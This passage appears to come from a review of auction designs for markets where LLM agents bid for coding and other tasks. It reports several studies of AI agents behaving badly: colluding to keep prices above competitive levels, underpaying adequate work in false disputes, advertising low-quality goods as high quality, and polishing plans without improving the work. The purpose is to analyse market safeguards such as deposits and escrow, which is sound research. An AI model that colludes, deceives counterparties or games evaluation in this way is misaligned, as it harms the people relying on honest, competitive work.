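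An agent can also gain by making its plan more appealing without improving its work. The platform's memory records which plans won auctions but not whether the winners solved their tasks. Alazraki and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that many settings have no reliable way to check results. For code with a test suite, though, the platform could also record successes.

Some revisions probably improved the work. Among the revised coding plans that won, 41% included more systematic testing, while 26% had a clearer layout, which may have mainly impressed the graders. The full auction solved about five more tasks than the version without revisions, a difference of 1.2 percentage points.

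In this system, each agent works from the winning plan. An independent seller could submit a thorough plan and then do something cheaper, unless the buyer checked the steps or paid only for a successful result. The seller might also be reluctant to submit a good plan, because the buyer and rival agents could use its ideas without paying.

### What a bid adds to the platform's estimate

A platform that keeps records of past work can estimate an agent's chance of success without asking the agent. Fradkin and Krishnan compare this with advertising auctions, which combine advertisers' bids with a statistical model of each advert's relevance. In a coding version, the platform would supply an estimate *q* for each agent, and the agent would bid only its ask, the price it wants for a successful fix. The score would be *q*(*V* − ask), and a successful winner would receive the price that makes its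 score equal to the runner-up's.

As in the simpler auction that pays only for a fix, an agent's best ask is its cost per success, based on its own estimate of its chance of success. This holds even if the platform's *q* is wrong, as long as the agent's current bid doesn't affect *q*.

Suppose a fix is worth $90, and each agent starts with the same estimate of its chance as the platform.

| | Token cost | Chance of success | Ask | Score |
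|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $6 | 60% | $10 | 48 |
| Agent B | $20 | 80% | $25 | 52 |

B wins and receives $30 if it succeeds, because at that price its score would be 0.8 × ($90 − $30) = 48, equal to A's. Its expected profit is 0.8 × $30 − $20 = $4. If B saw a problem in the issue and lowered its own estimate to 50%, it would ask for $40, its score would fall to 40, and A would win. B's higher bid would give the platform information that its records lacked.

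Good news has less effect. Suppose A has just fixed a related bug and knows that its chance of fixing this issue is 90%. Its ask falls to $6.67, but its score rises only to 50, because the platform still uses 60% for *q*. B wins, even though A's true expected surplus is $75 and B's is $52. A's information is worth $27 to the buyer but lowers A's ask by only $3.33. The less an attempt costs relative to the value of a fix, the less an agent's ask reflects its chance of success.

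Models' own confidence may also add little information beyond a platform's records. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng tested two models on 500 multi-step questions and scored how closely the wording of the models' answers matched the correct answers, from 0 to 100. Choosing a model at random for each step scored 50.4, an auction using raw confidence scored 51.4, and the calibrated auction scored 54.3. A router that chose models by comparing each step with earlier examples, without input from the models, scored 54.1.

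In that test, the platform could study both models in advance. Agents could contribute more if their owners had information the platform couldn't obtain, such as notes from earlier work on the same repository. Chen, Xin and colleagues report that their auction offered a better trade-off between cost and performance than central routers, and that it improved further when providers could use such local information.

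## A platform on which providers learn their costs

An agent that does many similar jobs can learn its average cost from its own bills, without forecasting the cost of any single job. In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026) design a repeated reverse second-price auction for bidders that don't initially know this average. A user sends a platform a stream of similar queries, such as maths questions, and several providers, each running a language model, compete to answer them. If every provider bids the average of its past costs, nearly all the queries eventually go to the cheapest provider that meets the user's quality standard.

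Providers bid before they see the query, so each bid covers an average query, and a provider doesn't need to be able to tell cheap queries from expensive ones. The user pays for every answer, right or wrong, so providers bid their cost per attempt rather than their cost per success. A provider's quality affects only whether it may compete.

### How the platform chooses and pays

The platform begins by giving each provider one query and paying it the cap, an amount at least as large as the cost of any query. After that, it grades every answer from 0 to 1 and keeps an average grade for each provider. A provider may compete if its average grade plus a margin for error reaches the user's minimum. For a provider that has answered *m* queries, the margin is

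*β*(*m*) = √( ln(2π²*Nm*² / 3*δ*) / 2*m* )

Here *N* is the number of providers and *δ* is the probability of error that the platform accepts. With four providers and a *δ* of 5%, the margin is 31 percentage points after 80 answers and 6 points after 3,000. Because the margin is wide for new providers, the platform excludes weak ones only when it has enough evidence.

Some rounds are for exploration. The platform sets a minimum number of queries that every eligible provider should have answered by now, and this minimum grows more slowly than the total number of queries. If any eligible providers are below the minimum, the platform ignores the bids, picks one of these providers at random and pays it the cap. These rounds give every eligible provider enough queries for the platform to judge its quality and for the provider to learn its own costs.

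In all other rounds, the platform subtracts a confidence bonus from each bid to get an index, and chooses the provider with the lowest index. The bonus is the cap times *β*(*m*), which is larger for providers with less experience. The platform pays the winner the lowest rival index plus the winner's own bonus, up to the cap. Suppose two providers bid as follows, in millionths of a dollar.

| | Bid | Confidence bonus | Index |
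|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 45 | 4 | 41 |
| Provider B | 52 | 10 | 42 |

A wins and receives 42 + 4 = 46. It would have won with any bid below 46, and its bid does not affect its pay, so the usual second-price argument applies within the round. A would have received 52 in an ordinary second-price auction, but B's bonus lowers A's pay. If B's bonus had been 12, B would have won despite its higher bid and received 41 + 12 = 53.

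### What the theorem guarantees

A bid also affects later rounds, because winning changes a provider's bonus and what it knows about its costs. The main theorem is therefore more limited than the one for a single auction. It concerns a provider's estimated profit, which is the expected sum of each payment minus the provider's cost estimate at the time, over all the queries it serves from now on.

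The theorem fixes any strategies for the rivals and any history of the platform that is consistent with what the provider has seen. Let *T* be the total number of queries and *θ* the rivals' true distributions of cost and quality, neither of which the provider knows. If the provider always bids its current cost estimate, its estimated profit is at least zero for every *T* and *θ*. For every other strategy, it also satisfies

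min *U*(bid the estimate; *T*, *θ*) ≥ min *U*(other strategy; *T*, *θ*)

where *U* is estimated profit and each minimum is the lowest level that profit can reach or approach over all possible *T* and *θ*. The inequality is strict if the current round is an auction in which the provider may compete, and its cost estimate and its bid under the other strategy lie on opposite sides of the price that decides whether it wins.

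The proof relies on the possibility that the current query is the last. In that case only this round's profit counts, and bidding the estimate is the best way to maximize it. If more queries follow, a provider that keeps bidding its estimate never expects to lose money on them, so the worst case is that the queries stop now, and no other strategy can guarantee more profit in that case. Rontogiannis and colleagues show that the argument works for any method of estimating the cost, including one that starts from prior beliefs.

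Bidding the estimated cost is not a dominant strategy, because it is not the best bid in every case. In their counterexample, two equally good providers have costs of $0.10 and $0.20, the cap is $1, and each has served one query.

| | Third query | Fourth query | Cheaper provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid their costs | Cheaper provider wins and receives $0.20 | Other provider wins | $0.10 |
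| Cheaper provider bids $0.30 | Other provider wins | Cheaper provider wins and receives $0.51 | $0.41 |

The cheaper provider loses the third query on purpose, which uses up part of its rival's confidence bonus. The rival's index is then higher on the fourth query, so the cheaper provider is paid more. After that, each provider has served as many queries as it would have under honest bidding, so the cheaper provider loses nothing later. The trick requires the cheaper provider to know a good deal about its rival.

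If all the other providers bid their estimates, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the most a provider can gain per query from any other strategy shrinks toward zero as the number of queries grows. This holds for both actual and estimated profit, so bidding the estimate is an approximate Nash equilibrium. A provider's average gain can still include an amount proportional to *δ*, which disappears only if the platform knows the total number of queries in advance and sets *δ* accordingly.

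The results for the platform hold with the same probability. The share of queries going to any provider other than the cheapest qualified one shrinks toward zero, and the average price approaches the second-lowest average cost among qualified providers. With the best exploration schedule, the error in the price is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of queries, so halving the error takes about eight times as many queries.

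Exact truthfulness is possible in a related setting, but it slows learning. In *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*, Chen, Feng and Zhao (2026) study producers that know their costs and submit one bid at the start. The platform must learn the value of each producer's work in each kind of situation. In their explore-then-commit auction, the platform first assigns work without looking at the bids and pays enough to cover any producer's cost. It then freezes its value estimates and uses them in every later auction. Bids cannot influence these estimates, so bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy.

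They compare this with a version that freezes the estimates used for payments but keeps updating the ones used to choose producers. That version is only approximately truthful. In a simulation with three producers and three situations, where each job was worth at most 1, it lost 528 in total surplus in a million rounds of honest bidding, compared with 5,235 for explore-then-commit. In 50,000 rounds, the losses were 370 and 712. When the producers searched for profitable bids, the approximately truthful version lost about 805 (standard error 324). Exact truthfulness therefore sacrifices relatively little surplus when there are few rounds, which is also when strategic bidding did the most damage.

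### Simulated providers

Rontogiannis and colleagues tested their platform with small Llama and Qwen models on two benchmarks, GSM8K (1,319 grade-school maths problems) and GPQA (546 graduate-level science questions). They used recorded answers, 128 per model for each question, and went through each benchmark repeatedly until they had simulated 70,000 queries. They ran each simulation 30 times. The table shows results for the final pass, in millionths of a dollar per query.

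| | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Providers (qualified) | 9 (3) | 4 (2) |
| Average cost of the cheapest qualified provider | 16.1 | 43.0 |
| Second-lowest average cost among qualified providers | 34.4 | 50.7 |
| Cheapest qualified provider's list price | 20.1 | 53.8 |
| Average payment in auction rounds | 27.5 | 47.4 |
| Average payment including exploration | 30.3 | 48.3 |
| Queries sent to the cheapest qualified provider | 96% | 97% |

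On GPQA, the user paid 12% less than the list price in auction rounds and 10% less overall, but on GSM8K the user paid 37% more in auction rounds and 51% more overall. Qwen2.5-3B, the cheapest qualified provider on GSM8K, had less than half the cost of its nearest qualified rival, and a second-price auction lets the winner keep the difference. Always picking the eligible provider with the lowest list price would have sent nearly every GSM8K query to the same model for 20.1.

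On GPQA, the auction payment was below the second-lowest cost because the confidence bonuses still differed. By the end, the winner's bonus was about 1.2 and its rival's was about 4.5, so the payment was 50.7 − 4.5 + 1.2 = 47.4.

The high routing shares depend on the choice of providers. When all nine models competed on GPQA under a lower quality threshold, only 78% of the final queries went to the cheapest qualified model. Another model was 2.8 percentage points below the threshold, and 70,000 queries were not enough to exclude it.

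The platform learned much faster in the simulations than the theorems guarantee, so the simulations are better evidence of its speed. The routing theorem guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that the cheapest qualified provider will be the most used after 63,740 queries in the GSM8K setting, which is within the 70,000 simulated, and after 153,697 in the GPQA setting with four providers. The bound on the average price applies only after about 1.3 million queries in the GSM8K setting and 3.9 million in the GPQA setting.

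The experiments don't show how providers would choose to bid, because the researchers programmed each provider to submit its average past cost. They calculated those costs by dividing list prices by 1.25. In a further test on GPQA, they programmed the providers to bid above or below their estimates. When all of them erred by the same amount in the same direction, the best provider still served 82% of the queries over the whole run. When it overbid by about 9% of its cost and its rivals underbid by the same amount, its share fell to 44%. When these errors grew to 13%, its share fell to 4%. GPT-4o's average underbid in the earlier sealed-bid experiments was also about 13% of the average value, so unequal bidding mistakes of this size are plausible for some models.

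### From exam questions to GitHub issues

Rontogiannis and colleagues say their platform best suits large volumes of a recurring task with reliable grading, such as coding tasks with automated tests. Tests can grade solutions to many GitHub issues, but enough volume is harder to obtain. The cheapest qualified provider became the most used only after about 10,000 queries on GSM8K and 30,000 on GPQA.

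The first pass through GPQA is a better guide to a coding market, because it has 546 questions, about as many as the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In that pass, with four providers, the platform sent 15% of queries to the cheapest qualified provider and 71% to providers below the quality threshold. It got 10% of answers right, compared with 14% for a simpler rule that picked eligible providers at random. The auction did worse because it favoured low bids, and the cheapest models were the least accurate.

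Early mistakes cost little when queries are cheap. The user would have paid about $3.29 for all 70,000 GPQA queries, but attempting 30,000 GitHub issues at $6 each would cost $180,000.

Small differences in quality also take a long time to detect. The platform excludes an agent roughly when its margin for error shrinks to the agent's shortfall from the threshold. With four agents and a *δ* of 5%, excluding an agent five percentage points below the threshold would take about 4,600 attempts by that agent, or nearly $28,000 at $6 each. The six models in MarketBench had pass rates within about five points of one another, so a threshold set within that range would require similar precision.

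The cap creates a further expense because coding costs vary so much. Suppose the average attempt costs $6 but the cap has to be $50 to cover the longest ones. Exploration took up 47% of the rounds in the first GPQA pass. If it took up the same share of 500 coding issues, the buyer would pay the $50 cap on 235 of them, a total of $11,750 for work that cost the agents about $1,410.

Averaging also discards differences between issues. In the earlier example of four issues that cost an agent between $4 and $16, the agent would bid its $10 average every time, and the work would cost $40 on average instead of $32. The platform could run a separate auction for each repository or type of issue, but agents would then have fewer jobs to learn from in each auction. Rontogiannis and colleagues suggest sharing estimates across tasks as future work.

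Their model also assumes that a provider's costs and quality stay the same on average. A provider that updates its agent would break this assumption, and the platform's running average would be slow to reflect the change. Suppose an agent solves 90% of its first 10,000 jobs, the threshold is 80%, and the provider then switches to a cheaper model that solves 50%. The agent could do another 3,333 jobs before its average fell to 80%, and somewhat more before the average fell below the threshold by more than the margin for error. Until then, the provider would profit from the switch, since the platform pays for wrong answers too. The platform could reduce this problem by giving more weight to recent jobs, but it would then have less data for each estimate.

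The design would work better for cheap, repetitive coding jobs, such as dependency updates across thousands of projects, than for the varied issues in one repository.

### Auctions along a chain of agents

Some tasks need several agents to work in turn. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), agents buy and sell a partly finished task. The winner of each auction pays the previous agent for the task, does some work on it and sells it on. The agent that finishes the task collects the reward. The highest bid wins because the agents are buyers. An agent's value for the task is what it expects to receive for its improved version, minus its own costs.

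Chang and colleagues had shown earlier that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price version if agents are myopic, meaning they consider only the profit on the current sale. An agent that looked further ahead might overpay now to steer the task toward a step where it could win again. The theorem for the procurement platform gives a similar result for a different reason, since in its worst case the current query is the last.

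The chain works only if bids are truthful and each seller receives what its work is worth. Gemp and colleagues compare three formats. The table shows the payments under each if the two highest bids are 80 cents and 60 cents.

| Format | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Platform adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 60¢ | 80¢ | 20¢ |
| Credit-conserving second-price | 60¢ | 60¢ | 0¢ |
| First-price | 80¢ | 80¢ | 0¢ |

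Chang and colleagues avoided the subsidy by assuming that every agent has an exact clone, which makes the two highest bids equal. But the winner then pays its full value and makes no profit, so its owner has no reason to take part. Owners also have no reason to clone their agents, because competition between the clones would eliminate their profits.

Gemp and colleagues therefore studied agents that are similar but not identical. In the first-price auctions, each agent used a small neural network to learn the value of a task and how far below that value to bid, while the language model that did the work stayed fixed. With mirror descent, the most successful method, an agent bids a smaller fraction of the value after a win and a larger fraction after a loss. An agent that values a task at 50 cents and bids 80% of that value offers 40 cents, and makes 10 cents if it wins and its estimate is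 right.

The researchers programmed the agents in the two second-price formats to bid their estimated values, so these experiments don't test whether learning agents would choose to bid truthfully.

The first test was a simulated translation market, in which agents translated a text in steps from one language to another for a final reward of $1. With only one agent for each step, the first-price and credit-conserving markets collapsed because a lone buyer could bid almost nothing, so the agents before it could not cover their costs. The ordinary second-price market kept going, but the platform had to subsidize a single sale by as much as 88 cents. With four competitors at each step, all three formats achieved high success rates.

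The researchers then used first-price auctions on tasks for real language models. News Market requires agents to gather facts from four collections of invented documents, and HotpotQA requires them to combine facts from different paragraphs. The table compares the market with a single agent that plans and carries out all the steps. Costs are per task and include the cost of running a central model that rates how useful each market agent would be.

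| | News Market success | News Market cost | HotpotQA success | HotpotQA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |
| Single Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
| Single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |

The market came close to the larger model's success rate on News Market for about a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, it cost eight times as much as the single small agent and did no better. How the agents learned to bid also made a large difference. With PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, success fell to 40% on News Market and 58% on HotpotQA, below the single small agent on both.

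A third test used competition mathematics. Agents bid to write, check and improve solutions, and another agent bid to submit the current solution. The auction solved 74.8% of problems, compared with 72.6% for a model prompted to decide when to stop and 69.2% for a single attempt.

These results are stronger evidence for learned bidding than for agents' self-knowledge. In News Market and HotpotQA, the bidding networks used the central model's usefulness ratings on a 0–10 scale. None of the tests involved coding, and a bidding network for GitHub issues would need to learn from many completed jobs.

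### Collusion among repeat bidders

Providers that meet in thousands of auctions can profit by cooperating. In the GPQA setting, only two providers qualify, with costs of 43.0 and 50.7, and the cap is 75. Ignoring exploration and confidence bonuses, honest bidding earns the cheaper provider 7.7 per query and the other nothing. If they took turns winning while the other bid the cap, the cheaper provider would average about 16 per query and the other about 12.

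The second-price rule makes such an agreement easy to keep. The provider whose turn it is to win can bid zero, because its rival's bid sets its pay. If the rival broke the agreement and tried to win, the zero bid would set the price, and the rival would do the work for nothing. Rontogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that their platform may be vulnerable to collusion. In their model, a provider's bid depends only on its own past costs and grades, but a real provider would also see its payments. If it knew the bonuses, it could work out its closest rival's bid and check whether the rival was keeping the agreement.

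High prices alone don't prove collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) defines collusion as coordination combined with prices above the competitive level. Payments on GSM8K were 71% above the winner's cost, but they would not count as collusion, because the winner's nearest qualified rival had higher costs and nobody coordinated.

Agents can reach such arrangements without explicitly agreeing to them. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that in a simple pricing game, two learning algorithms that each pursue only their own profit can arrive at arbitrarily high prices without communicating. It cites earlier work that found the same possibility in auctions. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), simulated bidders learned to keep their profits above competitive levels without being told to collude, particularly when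 network limits were binding. The paper calls its results an alarm bell rather than conclusive evidence. A quality threshold that leaves only two eligible coding agents could also weaken competition.

Language models can coordinate when their prompts encourage it. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) prompted agents acting as buyers to signal cooperation with low bids and to punish a rival that exploited them. Over ten rounds, the agents lowered their bids together and approached the best outcome for them as a group. Coding agents sell their work, so they would coordinate by raising their bids together.

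A program that always submits an agent's current cost estimate cannot take part in such a scheme, because it doesn't respond to what rivals do. But each agent's owner decides whether to use that program, and the owners would profit from collusion.

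## Diagon: when the buyer judges the work and sets the payment

Tests can't measure success on some coding jobs, such as making a settings page clearer. A buyer that both judges the work and sets the payment can save money by finding fault. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built an experimental market where AI agents judge all the work they buy and decide what to pay for it.

### How the market works

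The market has 25 agents, five on each of five small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GLM 4.7 Flash. The five agents on each model have different specialities, such as coding or data science, each with its own instructions and helper scripts. Every agent buys and sells work. In each round it receives two tasks, which it has to offer to the others because it can't do them itself.

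The other agents submit sealed bids, each with a price and a written proposal. The buyer weighs the price, the proposal and the bidder's record, then picks a contractor or rejects all the bids. The contractor chooses one of three Claude models to do the work and pays for the tokens. Each contract counts as ten units of work, because the agents also spend tokens on bidding and evaluating. When contracts covered only one unit, 16 of 27 agents were bankrupt after 12 rounds.

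The 234 tasks come from three benchmarks, so each result has an objective score, but the buyer doesn't see that score before paying. The buyer inspects the work and pays between 50% and 100% of the winning bid. Every six rounds, the market deactivates the poorest agent and adds a copy of the richest.

### Bidding for an uncertain payment

This arrangement doesn't meet two conditions that the second-price result depends on. The winner's pay is a share of its own bid, so a higher bid raises its pay if it still wins. The winner also can't be sure of receiving the agreed price, even if its work is good.

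Suppose an agent's cost is $6 and it expects to receive 80% of its bid on average. It breaks even with a bid of $7.50, since 80% of $7.50 is $6. If it bid its $6 cost, it would receive $4.80 on average and lose $1.20. As in any pay-as-bid auction, it has to bid above its break-even point, here $7.50, to make a profit. The best bid here also depends on how the buyer weighs price against the proposal.

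A second-price auction could still work if payment were uncertain. If the winner received an average of 80% of the second-lowest bid, regardless of its own bid, a risk-neutral agent with a $6 cost would have a dominant strategy of bidding $7.50. But the ranking of bids would depend on what each agent expected buyers to pay. An agent with a $6 cost that expected to receive 60% would bid $10 and lose to an agent with an $8 cost that expected 95% and bid $8.42. That result is good if the first agent does poor work, but bad if it is merely too pessimistic about buyers.

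### What the buyers paid

Liu and colleagues analysed 1,957 trades from three runs of the basic market. The last column of the table applies the average payments from those trades to a job that costs the contractor $6.

| Benchmark score | Trades | Average share of bid paid | Break-even bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 718 | 59% | $10.12 |
| 1–49% | 78 | 67% | $8.93 |
| 50–99% | 358 | 87% | $6.91 |
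| 100% | 803 | 98% | $6.12 |

Across all trades, buyers paid about 80% of the winning bid. In 39% of trades, they paid less than 95% of it, which the paper counts as underpayment. Much of this underpayment was for failed work. But buyers also underpaid for 14% of the work that scored at least 50%, the paper's threshold for adequate work, and the paper calls these cases false disputes. The false dispute rate was 17% when the buyer ran on GLM and about 2% when it ran on GPT, so a contractor's pay depended partly on which model judged its work.

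Buyers recognised very good work fairly reliably, underpaying for only 5% of results that scored 90% or more. They had more trouble with results that scored between 30% and 70%, where underpayment rates ranged from 41% to 65%. The overall figures imply that they also made mistakes in the contractor's favour, paying at least 95% of the bid for roughly a quarter of the inadequate work.

The guaranteed half can make careless work profitable. Suppose a careful attempt costs $6 and scores 100%, while a careless one costs $2 and scores zero. With a $7 bid and the average payments in the table, the careful attempt makes a profit of $0.86 and the careless one makes $2.15. Careful work is more profitable only if the bid is above about $10.34. If the buyer paid only for a fix that passed its tests, the careless contractor would lose its $2. In Diagon, the main deterrent to careless work is the damage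 to the contractor's record.

The buyers paid more than a purely selfish agent would in a single trade. In the paper's profit formula, a buyer earns the task's reward minus its payment and its own computing costs, so it would always earn the most by paying half. The buyers may have paid more to protect their records, or because of how the model was trained. None of the reported experiments removed the records to test this.

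Liu and colleagues found that agents still produced better work when they could trade than when they could only do their own tasks or decline them. Trade raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and the share of adequate results from 50% to 59%. The surplus per completed task (its quality-adjusted value minus computing costs) was 1.58 times as high with trade, and about a third of that advantage came from sending tasks to agents with the right skills. Since the alternative was no trade, the comparison doesn't show whether payment at the buyer's discretion works better than payment based on tests.

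### Changing identities, instructions and selection

Liu and colleagues then changed one feature of the market at a time, with three runs for each change.

| Change to the market | Trades underpaid |
|---|---|
| None | 39.1% |
| Agents told to be collaborative | 39.1% |
| Agents told to be honest | 41.6% |
| Agents told to be adversarial | 43.2% |
| Agents can see which model others use | 44.2% |
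| Selection pressure tripled | 45.6% |
| All agents use the same model | 46.0% |

Revealing the agents' models reduced the share of trades between agents on different models from 86% to 67%. If agents had chosen partners at random, the share would have been about 83%, because 20 of an agent's 24 possible partners use a different model. Agents showed a clear preference for their own model only when they could identify it. A buyer with this preference may pass over a cheaper or better bid. Automatically awarding the job to the lowest bidder keeps this preference from affecting the choice, but it also prevents the buyer from rejecting that bidder for a good reason.

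The rise in underpayment among agents told to be honest was only borderline significant, and it isn't necessarily bad, because an honest buyer should pay less for failed work that other buyers would have accepted. The table combines underpayment for good and bad work, so it doesn't show whether the buyers became less fair or more discerning.

Individual decisions were less stable than these averages. The researchers asked agents to reconsider 500 payments under paraphrased instructions, such as "pay truthfully" instead of "pay honestly". The overall underpayment rate changed by less than three percentage points, but the agents made the same decision about whether to underpay in only 82–84% of cases. Some of the changes may come from the ordinary randomness of a model's answers.

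### Reputation and deposits

Agents in Diagon can look up how much of the agreed price others have paid and received. Buyers that paid a larger share tended to finish richer, with a correlation of 0.44. This could mean that contractors reward reliable buyers, or that successful agents can afford to pay more. When a buyer underpaid for adequate work, both sides tended to have worse records than agents in trades that went smoothly. Such cases continued even as records accumulated, and in a run extended from 24 to 48 rounds, the overall underpayment rate kept rising.

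Records also deter cheating only if agents can't easily discard them. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a service provider that can cheat once, abandon its damaged reputation and start again. The provider compares the immediate gain with the future business it would lose and the cost of recovering. A good reputation brings in more work, which increases both the business it could lose and the amount it could steal. The same comparison applies to a buyer. If it can withhold $5 from each of 20 contractors and then replace its identity at a total cost of $60, it gains $40. Diagon's agents can't change identities, so its results don't cover this kind of cheating.

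An agent that forfeits a deposit loses money immediately, in addition to the damage to its reputation. Diagon's design allows for upfront deposits and different reputation rules, but Liu and colleagues report no results for either. The closest evidence on deposits comes from *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a shop where GPT-4o agents sold goods to other GPT-4o agents at fixed prices. Sellers privately chose whether to make high-quality or low-quality goods, and could advertise either as high quality.

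When only buyers' ratings restrained them, the sellers often exploited this freedom. In another version, a seller could back its claim with a deposit. A buyer could pay a fee to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if the claim was false. For example, a seller that saves $4 by supplying a worse product loses $1 overall if it forfeits a $5 deposit. With deposits available, deception fell and the market produced more total benefit.

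This worked in a setting where buyers learned the true quality after purchase and only a false claim could cost the seller its deposit. In Diagon, the buyer has only its own opinion of the work. If that opinion also determined who got the deposit, the buyer would have more reason to reject good work. It can already save $5 by disputing a $10 job, and a $10 deposit could raise that gain to $15.

Proposals for agent markets therefore give the decision to someone other than the buyer. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain under which the buyer puts the payment in escrow and an evaluator decides whether to release or refund it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that the contractor also post a deposit, and that a buyer who wants to dispute the work match it. If software cannot resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents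 decides it.

Suppose a buyer disputes good work, and would save $5 if it won but lose a $10 deposit if it lost. It would profit on average only if its chance of winning was above two-thirds. The panel therefore has to be reasonably accurate, but a panel of models like Diagon's buyers might also struggle to judge half-finished work. The proposal does not include an experiment.

### When the buyer can ignore the second price

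Diagon has no second-price condition, so its results measure how agents judge and pay for work under a form of pay-as-bid. Two claims about second-price coding auctions are inferences from the break-even formula: agents would raise their bids to allow for underpayment, and different expectations about payment would send work to the wrong agent. The reported results also don't show that Diagon's contractors adjusted their bids to allow for underpayment. Median bids ranged from about $2.50 for DeepSeek and Claude agents to $7.50 for Gemini agents, although all of them could hire the same three models to do the work. Some of that gap may reflect different ideas about a reasonable price.

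The tasks also differ from GitHub issues. Only 47 of the 234 come from the benchmark that includes software engineering. Another 112 require facts from data sources, and 75 require correctly written function calls. The buyers ran on small, cheap models, and a leading model might be much better at recognising a partly correct patch.

An experiment with people comes closer to testing the second-price rule. In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, Dianat and Freer (2021) had two participants bid for an item and a third act as the seller, who kept the revenue. In one version, the winner automatically paid the second-highest bid. In another, the instructions stated the same rule, but the seller could charge any price up to the winner's bid. The winner never saw the other bid, so they couldn't tell whether the price was right.

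In theory, such a seller charges the winner its full bid, and bidders respond as they would in a pay-as-bid auction. The actual bids fell between those of the two formats.

| Format | Typical bid as a share of value |
|---|---|
| Pay-as-bid | 74% |
| Second-price rule stated, but seller sets the price | 83% |
| Binding second-price rule | 101% |

Of the 48 sellers, 45 overcharged at least once. On average, sellers took 60% of the gap between the two bids. When the instructions left out the second-price rule but gave sellers the same powers, they took more of the gap and the typical bid fell to 75%. The rule therefore restrained sellers somewhat even though nobody enforced it, much as Diagon's buyers usually paid more than the minimum.

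In the equivalent case for a coding job with bids of $6 and $9, the buyer owes the winner $9 but keeps 60% of the $3 gap and pays $7.20. Each extra dollar on the winning bid would then raise the payment by 60 cents, so an agent that expected this would have reason to bid above its cost. Whether language models would do so is untested. In the sealed-bid experiments where models bid exactly their value, the experimenters followed the stated rule.

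Vickrey's safeguard, which lets the winner see the bid that set its price, would expose this kind of cheating. But it would not help a contractor whose buyer accepts the $9 price and then pays $4.50, saying the work is poor.
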